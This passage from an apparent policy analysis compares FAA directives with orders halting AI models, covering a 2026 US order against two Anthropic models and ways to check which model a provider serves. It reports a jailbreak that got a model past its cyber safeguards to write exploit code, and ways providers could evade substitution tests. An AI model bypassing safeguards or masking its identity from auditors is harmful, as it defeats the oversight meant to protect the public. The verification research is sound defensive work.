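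Directives can also exclude safe copies. When a manufacturer redesigns a faulty part, many directives name only the redesigned part as the remedy. If another company later gets approval for a copy of the redesigned part, an airline that installs the copy may not meet the directive's literal terms.

In June 2015 airlines including American and Delta asked the FAA to clarify the matter. They asked through a committee of the Modification and Replacement Parts Association (MARPA), the trade association for makers of such parts. MARPA (2015) argued that copied parts should need no separate approval, because the FAA considers the directive before approving them. It accepted that an exception might be necessary if the directive concerned a larger assembly, since a new part might not fix a fault elsewhere in the assembly.

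This argument is convincing for a part whose design is identical to the redesigned original. For a part that qualified through tests, the argument depends on whether the FAA engineers considered the directive when they approved the part. That may be hard to establish later because, as MARPA acknowledged, the FAA seldom mentions the directive in its approval.

Makers of copies also need to know which original parts a directive covers. In a January 2007 directive about the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, the FAA reported an earlier comment from MARPA, which objected to directives that rely on manufacturers' private bulletins without making them public. Manufacturers generally send these bulletins to aircraft owners and operators, but MARPA said that specialist shops now did most maintenance and that directives also affected these shops and the makers of alternative parts. MARPA warned that a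 court might invalidate a directive that left out essential instructions. Anyone who held a copy of an AI model could raise much the same objection to a halt order that identified the models only in a confidential annex they could not read.

### Extending the MD-11 directive to the DC-10

EASA knew which software version to prohibit on the A320, but the FAA had much less information when it grounded the MD-11, a three-engine airplane used mainly for freight. On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 and the pylon attaching it to the wing broke away during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. Three pilots and 12 people on the ground died.

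Four days later the FAA issued an emergency directive covering only the MD-11 and MD-11F. It prohibited further flight until the operator had inspected the airplane and made any necessary repairs using an FAA-approved method. On 14 November the FAA replaced it with a directive that also covered two MD-10 models and seven DC-10 models. Neither directive prohibited DC-10 flights during the six days between them.

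The FAA gave its engineering reason for the extension in one sentence, saying that the engine-pylon structure of the MD-11 is "similar in design" to that of the added models. It did not report finding damage on any DC-10, and investigators had not yet established why the engine had come off. The agency reasoned that if an unknown weakness in one pylon could cause an engine to detach, a pylon of similar design probably had the same weakness.

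The FAA used similarity to the MD-11 only to decide which models to add, and then named each one in the applicability statement. A DC-10 operator therefore did not need to judge how similar the two pylons were, as it might have under a vague order against all aircraft "similar to the MD-11". The method is good for drafters who must act before the cause is known.

The extension also caused little disruption, because few of the added airplanes were still flying. The FAA estimated that the whole directive affected 167 airplanes on the US register. According to ch-aviation, only seven DC-10s were active in the United States, four of them with 10 Tanker Air Carrier, and another eleven of the added airplanes were in storage. The FAA might have hesitated longer if a precaution based on similarity had grounded hundreds of passenger airplanes.

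Investigators later examined a steel bearing inside the pylon closely. Funk (2026) reported in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* that Boeing had recommended more detailed inspections of the bearings years before the crash. UPS had not required them, and told investigators that Boeing had wrongly said a bearing failure would not endanger the flight. At hearings in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had not realised such a failure could break the lugs holding the engine to the wing. The final accident report was not due until late 2026 or early 2027.

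In November 2025 the FAA did not know enough to write a narrower directive aimed at the bearing. The broad directive was costly for owners of sound airplanes. The FAA did not approve Boeing's procedure for returning the MD-11 to service until May 2026, six months after the grounding, as Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reported. By then UPS had retired its MD-11s.

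### The closest counterparts in AI

The AI equivalent of the A320 directive would order the provider of a hosted model to withdraw one version and go back to an earlier one. The provider could comply quickly, since it controls the machines that run the model. The order could also copy EASA's use of configurations by halting a set of weights only where the provider serves it without specified safeguards. Such an order could stop Claude Mythos 5 and leave Claude Fable 5 available.

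The comparison is weaker for numbering. Loading different software changes an ELAC's part number, which a mechanic can check. AI providers choose their own version names and can change a product without changing its name, as Anthropic did when it altered Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Configurations are also less stable in AI, because a provider can switch off a safety filter from a keyboard, while an airline needs workshop time to remove sharklets.

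The equivalent of section 39.15 would be a rule that a halt order still applies to a model after someone fine-tunes it. However, a modified aircraft is still a single aircraft with the same serial number, while fine-tuning leaves the original model in existence and creates a second one that may have a different name. A developer could make dozens of these in a week. If each needed its own approval under an equivalent of section 39.17, the regulator could soon have more applications than it could examine.

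An aircraft part made under licence to an identical design is like an exact copy of a model's weights under a new name. A part that another company designed to do the same job is more like a distilled copy. The maker of either part normally has to apply to the FAA for approval before selling it, so the agency has a record of who makes what. Distilling a model requires no such approval, so a regulator might not know that the copy exists.

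The closest AI equivalent to the MD-11 extension is an order against one model that the regulator extends to others from the same developer. Similar structure is much weaker evidence for AI models. The shape and material of a pylon largely determine where it will crack, but two AI models can have the same architecture and very different abilities, because those abilities depend on the weights. A regulator would have better grounds for an extension if the models shared much of their training or had all failed the same safety test. The FAA could compare designs it had already approved, and it added the DC-10 within six days. An AI regulator would probably need longer unless the developer had already run that test on all its models.

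## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that named two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic knew what to switch off and did so within hours. The order was less clear about which related models it covered and what the government thought was wrong with the two it named.

### The wording of the letters

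Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the form that export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Such a letter notifies a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticised the government for leaving the public in the dark about the threat. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

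HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a reposted trade-press article, reports that Anthropic needed an individual licence before sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, or releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter revising or rescinding it.

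The letter describes the models in two ways. Harvard Law Review quotes the phrase "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", which gives the developer, model names and version numbers, much like an applicability statement for Robinson Helicopter Company Model R44 helicopters. The sentence that states Anthropic's obligation is less specific. It requires a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models", with no version number, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

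The short phrase could also cover Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, which the company had been supplying to selected organisations since April, although a lawyer would probably read the phrase as shorthand for the long one. An FAA drafter who shortened a helicopter's model name in the same way could ground a helicopter that no engineer had found unsafe.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order in a second letter, which introduced another term. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick ended the licence requirement for supplying "the Claude Mythos 5 Model" to organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100. In the letter, Lutnick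 also mentioned Anthropic's commitments on "the Covered Models" and reserved the right to adjust the scope of the licence requirements on them.

The capital letters in "Covered Models" suggest a defined term, but the press reports quote no definition. Semafor and the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) both reported that the letter does not mention Fable 5. If so, the plural presumably refers back to the two models in the first letter. Anthropic could ask officials what they meant, but a customer planning around the order could not tell from the published quotations whether the term also included later models.

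*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes a letter of 30 June that ended the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models". Lutnick also announced in a post on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Citing the letter is safer than repeating the product names, because it cancels the whole order however broadly anyone had read it.

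### Model, weights or access

By its terms, the order restricted only foreign persons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic could identify the products the order covered, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained.

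Lutnick may have wanted that result. According to a reporter's post on Backlist, Amodei told Lutnick that the ban meant the company could not offer the model, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise argued that the government was trying to block Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. If so, an order to stop serving the two models would have been clearer, though export-control law presumably gave Lutnick no power to issue one.

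*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things such an order might control: the weights, dangerous content in the model's answers, and any access to the running model. The weights fit export-control law best. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees and left the public service running. Some answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary for a cyberattack. However, Harvard Law Review points out that the letter names the models and does not mention individual answers.

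Anthropic took the order to cover access to the models. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this new for two reasons. Commerce had never before claimed control over a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code. The department had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry relied, that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

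A Harvard Law Review essay questions whether sending someone a model's answer "releases" the model, since the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could reply that users can distil the model from its answers. The essay rejects this argument by comparing distillation with reverse engineering. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes compiled software, even though an engineer can laboriously recover its source code. The comparison is fair as a reading of the rules, although distilling a model may be easier than reverse-engineering a large program.

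No court settled the point. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Someone drafting an order under a purpose-made law could avoid the dispute by listing the prohibited acts, such as answering users' requests or copying the weights.

### One model under two names

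In the June system card, Anthropic calls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "two configurations" of one new language model. Four members of the House of Representatives referred to "a single AI model" in a letter of 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Fortune (2026) described Mythos 5 as Fable 5's "underlying model", and Semafor called Fable 5 "a weaker version of Mythos". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model if counted by weights and at least two if counted by safeguards, and Anthropic was planning a third version.

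Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version of the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. One paragraph of the announcement calls this version Fable 5, and another calls it Mythos 5. The order of 12 June would have covered the version under either name because it named both models. The letter of 26 June exempted only Mythos 5. If Anthropic had offered the biology version to one of the listed organisations that week, whether it needed a licence would have depended on whether the version counted as Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

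Mayer Brown notes that the second letter, which partly lifted the order, made no exemption for Fable 5. Read literally, the letter let a Canadian engineer at Anthropic use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. An engineer working directly on the weights would have been handling both at once. The distinction was probably unintended, and it arose because the names refer to ways of supplying the model as well as to the model itself.

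The two names did help Commerce restore Mythos 5 to defenders first. Only vetted organisations could get that model, so Commerce could do this by lifting the requirement for its name. An order that listed only a set of weights would have needed separate conditions on who could use them and with which safeguards.

### Weights, safeguards or the combination

The letter's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to the Reuters reporter Freifeld. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code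 showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic's system card gives some idea of what the weights can do without safeguards. The company tested Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards off and compared it with Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working exploit for the Firefox 147 browser | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
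| Available stages of attack completed in ExploitBench, a test on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Known vulnerabilities reproduced at the first try in CyberGym, a test on open-source software | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

On ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers consistently intervened in its tests. The cybersecurity ability is therefore in the weights, and the classifiers determine whether an ordinary user can access it.

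The alleged hazard with Fable 5 was therefore a combination of capable weights and a safeguard that someone had bypassed. The remedy supports this reading. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and mentioned no change to the weights. Commerce withdrew the order after re-evaluating the risk and securing commitments from the company. EASA's A320 directive likewise prohibited a combination of software and airframe.

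That explanation does not work for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had deliberately lifted its cybersecurity safeguards and relied on vetting customers instead. The Washington Examiner attributed the order to concern that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Semafor reported US concern about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. According to Fortune, an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company. If the concern was real, the hazard was the wrong people having a capable model's weights, and the annex of approved organisations was a sensible response.

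Both reports refer to "Mythos" without specifying a version. Mythos 5 had been out for three days when Lutnick signed the letter, and Mythos Preview for about two months. If the partner was using Mythos Preview, an order that named only version 5 missed the model that caused the concern.

### Testing the wording on related models

Whether the order would cover several of Anthropic's other models depends on which of the two phrases in the letter of 12 June is applied. The table applies each phrase as if the order were still in force.

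| Model | "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" | "the Mythos or Fable models" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Not covered | Covered, read literally |
| Opus 4.8 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fable 5 with the new classifier | Covered | Covered |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Doubtful | Covered |

Anthropic did not generally suspend Mythos Preview. On 12 June it promised that access to all its models other than Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would continue. Techzine reported initial confusion among the members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use these models to look for security flaws. At least some members could still use Mythos Preview, and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that it still had access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join the programme but learned that access was no longer possible. Anthropic did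 not explain why, so it is unclear whether the order was the reason.

Leaving Mythos Preview available is hard to reconcile with a concern about the weights. It scored close to Mythos 5 on two of the three tests in the table of results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also ran a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in which Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in none. Access to Mythos Preview was not limited to a few organisations either. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published ten days before the order, announced about 150 new organisations in addition to the roughly 50 original partners.

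A320 operators removed the fault by going back to an older software version, but Anthropic's partners went back to a model with much the same abilities as the one they had been using.

Neither phrase covers Opus 4.8, although "Fable 5" as a product had included both models, with Opus 4.8 standing in for Fable 5 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic treated them as separate models, which is the natural reading of the order, and shut down Fable 5 while keeping Opus 4.8 running under its own name. If Lutnick had prohibited the behaviour in Amazon's report instead of naming a model, Anthropic would probably have had to shut down Opus 4.8 too, since it found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities.

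The version that Anthropic released on 1 July raises the opposite problem. It is still called Fable 5, so both phrases cover it as well as the version that prompted the order. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests in routine coding. The quoted wording did not exempt corrected versions, so Anthropic needed a licence or another letter however good the classifier was. EASA's A320 directive, by contrast, specified in advance which software would return an airplane to service. The House members sought similar information when they asked what criteria Commerce would use to rescind the requirement.

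Baran reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, so the shared name could cause trouble again. The July release had at least the third set of safeguards under the name "Claude Fable 5", counting the change Anthropic had made by 11 June. A new order against "Claude Fable 5" would have to add a date or describe the safeguards to halt one version but not another.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September with their own model identifiers, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on the personal website mythos.one. Commerce had withdrawn the order two months earlier, so nobody had to decide whether it covered them. Under the long phrase, Anthropic could have argued that version 5.1 was a new model, just as the R44 II is a different model from the R44. Commerce could have answered that 5.1 was only a revision of 5. The short phrase would clearly have covered both new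 models, along with any later Fable or Mythos model, even one trained to remove the danger. Commerce instead handled successors by agreement. The commitments Baran lists include working with the government on release protocols for current and future models.

### Whether the order named the right product

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account, which Rozenshtein summarises. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. In his account, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. Sacks described the vulnerability as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Transformer reported that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security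 systems, which might take a few weeks.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. It said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Freifeld, citing a person close to Anthropic, reported that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

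Anthropic then checked whether the behaviour in Amazon's report was unique to Fable 5. Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic also tested eight other models on the single demonstration of an exploit, and all of them could produce it, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to the Mythos models.

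Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the test addresses the right question about Amazon's report. If eight other models can write the same demonstration, it is a poor reason to single out Fable 5. The result is weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have got from Fable 5. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, and Opus 4.8, which matched the output in the report, produced working Firefox exploits about a tenth as often as Mythos 5.

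Other evidence on the safeguards is mixed. Before the launch, testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute called these results interim. In a separate public contest against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each for one task. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Officials had some grounds for concern about Fable 5, but Amazon's report alone would not justify a worldwide halt.

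Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the ability was no longer confined to one American model. In one simulated attack, GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Around the time of the ban, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai had also released strong models, Kimi K2.7-Code and the open-weight GLM-5.2. The article conceded that none of this proved that the other models matched Mythos. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 completed 34% of the available stages, while Mythos 5 completed 78%.

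In the fifth of their twelve questions to Lutnick, the House members asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer or model, or whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same or a similar capability. They also asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and requested the results if it had. The FAA makes a similar choice when it decides whether an airworthiness directive should name an aircraft or an appliance such as a cabin seat. An order based on hacking ability would have to cover other developers' models with the same ability, so it would require a test for that ability.

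The members asked for an answer by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the order. Rozenshtein had written on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models of comparable ability. But in an August letter, US senators wrote that OpenAI had limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with officials (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also complained that Commerce and Anthropic had negotiated the end of the June order out of public view.

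## Naming a hosted model and checking which one is served

A customer's software chooses a hosted model by sending a short text string, the model identifier, with each request. For example, claude-fable-5 selects Claude Fable 5. A halt order could cite the identifier much as the FAA cites a part number, but the provider decides which model the identifier selects and can change that. The order's drafter therefore needs to know what the provider has promised to keep fixed. Checking compliance is harder, because the identifier on a request does not prove which weights produced the answer.

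### Identifiers, snapshots and aliases

Brand names are the least precise, because a provider can update a model and keep its name, as OpenAI (2026) did with the GPT-5.5 Instant update it announced on 28 May 2026. Providers also freeze particular versions, which they call snapshots, and many snapshot identifiers include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias is an identifier that the provider can later point to a newer snapshot.

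The drafter of a halt order can't always tell from a model identifier's format whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in identifiers starting with the 4.6 generation.

OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records five changes to the snapshot behind the alias between 28 May and 24 November 2026. An order against "chat-latest" would have to give a date to identify which of these models the regulator considered dangerous.

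The same model also has different identifiers on different clouds:

| Service | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 | claude-opus-4-6 |
| Amazon Bedrock | anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5-20251001-v1:0 | anthropic.claude-opus-4-6-v1 |
| Google Cloud | claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 | claude-opus-4-6 |

Amazon also sells Claude models through a second service, where customers use Anthropic's own strings without the "anthropic." prefix, according to AWS's *Available models*. An order could therefore list the model's name and every string that leads to it. It may also have to name the cloud companies. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* states that partners set their own retirement dates, so a model that Anthropic has withdrawn from its own service may still be running on a partner's.

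### What providers promise to keep fixed

Anthropic makes a fairly strong promise that it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier and that any updated version gets a new one. The promise does not cover aliases or the software around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text from the model's predictions. Anthropic warns that updates to this software occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

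Google promises less for its Gemini models. It advises most customers to use a "stable" identifier and says that stable models "usually don't change". For a "latest" alias, it gives two weeks' notice by email before switching to another model. Google's example of a stable identifier is gemini-3.5-flash, but on 8 October 2026 it deprecated that model and began automatically sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google, 2026).

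Suppose a regulator had ordered Google to halt "gemini-3.5-flash" on 9 October. By then, Google was using that identifier to serve Gemini 3.6 Flash. The order would have covered the old model if the identifier was read as a model name, or the new one, which the regulator might never have tested, if it was read as a string. On Google's cloud platform, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google's *Model versions*. That is much safer for a halt order, since a customer who gets an error at least knows that the model is gone.

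### One name for several models, and several names for one

Routing means sending requests to different models according to a rule, as when Anthropic's apps pass a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes an optional setting that gives software developers the same routing. With this setting on, the developer's software specifies claude-fable-5 in every request, but either model may produce the answer.

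One model can also be served under several identifiers. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare, which combines GPT-6.2 Astra with software for clinical questions. A hospital using it could reasonably ask whether an order against "gpt-6.2-astra" applied to it. The drafter could settle this by writing that the order covers the named model "under any identifier".

### How behaviour changes under a fixed name

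A model's behaviour can change, or differ between providers, while its name stays the same. Sometimes the cause is a prompt. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested companies that host the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and found one that adds its own system prompt to customers' requests. That company's answers were different enough that the paper's test for substituted models raised an alarm in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. Classifiers can have a similar effect, as with the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026.

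Numerical precision varies as well. Mei and colleagues examined 21 services that advertised Qwen3.8-27B. Ten ran the model with 8-bit numbers, three with 4-bit numbers and two with 16-bit numbers, and six did not state the precision.

Faults in serving software can make a sound model perform badly. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for them and advised customers to rerun their image evaluations. A regulator who tested the models on images before the fix would have measured the bug's effects too. Other changes matter less. In February, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said the weights were unchanged.

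At best, an inspector can therefore learn from a hosted model's identifier which weights the provider says it is using, but not which prompt, classifiers or numerical precision it uses with them.

### A two-sample test, step by step

An outsider can check a provider's claim by comparing answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to one question prove nothing. A two-sample test compares many answers from each source and asks whether the two collections differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the method for hosted models:

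1. Choose a set of prompts and a maximum answer length.
2. Send each prompt several times to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights, and to the suspect service, with the same settings for both.
3. Measure the similarity of any two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
4. Add the average similarity between two reference answers to the average between two suspect answers, then subtract twice the average between a reference answer and a suspect one. The result is the distance.
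5. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two new groups and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times to find out how large a distance chance alone produces.
6. Report a difference if only a small share of the random divisions, such as 5%, give a distance as large as the real one.

For example, suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, two suspect answers at 22, and a reference answer and a suspect answer at 15. The distance is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15), or 12. If both sources were the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions gave a distance of 12 or more, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

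Gao and colleagues tried this test on models they had altered themselves. They gave each model 25 snippets of Wikipedia to continue and used an average of ten answers per snippet. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across models that were quantised or watermarked (adjusted so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 training examples.

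They then tested 31 services from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. However, the test could not identify the cause of the differences. One company's version of Llama 3 8B gave answers about as far from those of Meta's weights as the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, but this does not prove that the company had swapped the model. A regulator who treated every detected difference as a substitution would accuse some companies that were running the right weights with unusual settings.

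### Newer tests for substitution

Later researchers tried to design tests that need fewer queries and are harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect service. The tester generates many answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, scores all the answers and records where the suspect one ranks. If the models are the same, the suspect answers should fall evenly across all ranks, but if they cluster at one end, the models probably differ. The paper also reports earlier findings that providers can evade detection by quantising a model or by randomly substituting another for some requests.

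*API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for such partial substitution. Honest providers choose different settings, which tend to shift all their answers a little, while a substitute model produces individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. The tester therefore uses the advertised model's weights to calculate how improbable each answer is, adjusts for any shift common to the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain extreme. The service fails if the count exceeds what honest settings normally produce.

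The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 ordinary honest services. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers coming from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. The two earlier tests detected nothing under the same conditions, but Mei and colleagues had adapted them themselves to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

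One of the failures matters for halt orders, because a regulator who orders a provider to go back to an earlier version would need to tell two releases of the same model apart. When the substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time on long answers, even when the substitute gave a quarter of them. Complete replacement should be easier to detect, but the result is a reason not to rely on the test alone.

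Unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models in countries where the developers do not offer it, often substitute a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 services from three resellers. They used a fingerprinting method that sends fixed questions and finds the closest match among known models. Eleven services matched the wrong model. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

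They also measured the error rates of fingerprinting and of the 2024 two-sample test on services whose real model they knew:

| Method | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Two-sample test | 4.7% | 18.7% |

There were only six such services, so these rates are rough. They are low enough to choose which companies to investigate, but a 3% chance of a false accusation is high for an order that carries penalties. If resellers kept advertising a model after a halt order, an inspector would need such a test to find out whether they were breaking the order by still serving it or selling something else under its name.

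### Looking for a halted model under another name

Most of these tests check whether a service really provides the model it advertises. An inspector enforcing a halt order may instead suspect that the halted model is still running under a new name. The two-sample test is poorly suited to confirming this, because "no difference found" may only mean that the sample was too small. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues caution that passing the test once does not certify a service or guarantee that it will provide the same model next week.

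A provider could also make the halted model look different without retraining it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared providers that all offered the same open-weight model. It could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in numerical precision and in the low-level software that does the arithmetic. A strict test of equality would therefore often report that two providers were serving different models when they were serving the same one.

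A better test is to find which known model the service most resembles. Zhang, Zhang and Qin request random numbers or short random strings, since models produce them with characteristic biases. Among 17 models, their method identified the right one 68% of the time from one answer and 98% from 32 answers. The inspector would have to include the halted model in the comparison set. Closely related models remained hard to tell apart, so a match might identify only the halted model's family.

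### When no trusted reference exists

All these methods need a reference to compare the suspect answers with. For an open-weight model, the tester can download the published weights. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, the usual reference is the developer's own service, which doesn't help if the developer is under suspicion. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service with its own earlier answers. This can reveal that something changed, but not which model was running at either time.

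A halt order can also make the original model unavailable for comparison. After Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, anyone without saved answers had nothing to compare with a suspected copy. A regulator should collect a large set of answers before issuing the order. The set should include answers to prompts that trigger the safeguards, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights and would presumably answer ordinary prompts in almost the same way.

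Providers are also reducing what outsiders can control and see. OpenAI does not let customers of GPT-6 Astra set the temperature, which governs how random the answers are, or see the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Google deprecated its own temperature setting in July 2026. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), differences between models in the same family may be subtle, and a provider can hide them with prompts or by editing the answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin mention work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

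### Logs, inspection and hardware attestation

A regulator with legal powers could get better evidence from the provider's routing logs, which can show which model received each request and when. Since the provider writes the logs, an inspector could send test requests from ordinary customer accounts and check that the logs record them correctly. This would expose careless record-keeping and some dishonesty, but a dishonest provider that recognised the test accounts could avoid detection.

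An inspector with access to the servers could check the weight files directly, for instance by comparing their digests with recorded values. The inspector could also run the weights on a chosen set of prompts to get the trusted reference outputs that outsiders lack. For a large provider, the difficulty is making sure the inspector sees the machines that serve the public.

Hardware attestation addresses part of that problem. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can calculate a digest of the software and data loaded into it and sign the digest with a key built into the chip. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the digest with the expected one. Cai and others evaluated this approach for hosted models in 2025, according to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues. Attestation shows only what one machine has loaded. To prove which model answered a particular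 customer, the protected area would also have to sign the answer, and the provider would have to build all this before any dispute arose.

In principle, a provider could instead attach to each answer a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it. Gao and colleagues rejected this as too slow for large models, citing a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to produce a proof for one prediction by a small image-recognition model.

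Inspection backed by logs is the practical choice for most halt orders, with outside tests used to decide where to inspect. The order should also require the provider to keep a sealed copy of the halted weights rather than delete them, because that copy is the best reference for checking whether the model is still running somewhere else.

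## Identifying model weights by cryptographic hash

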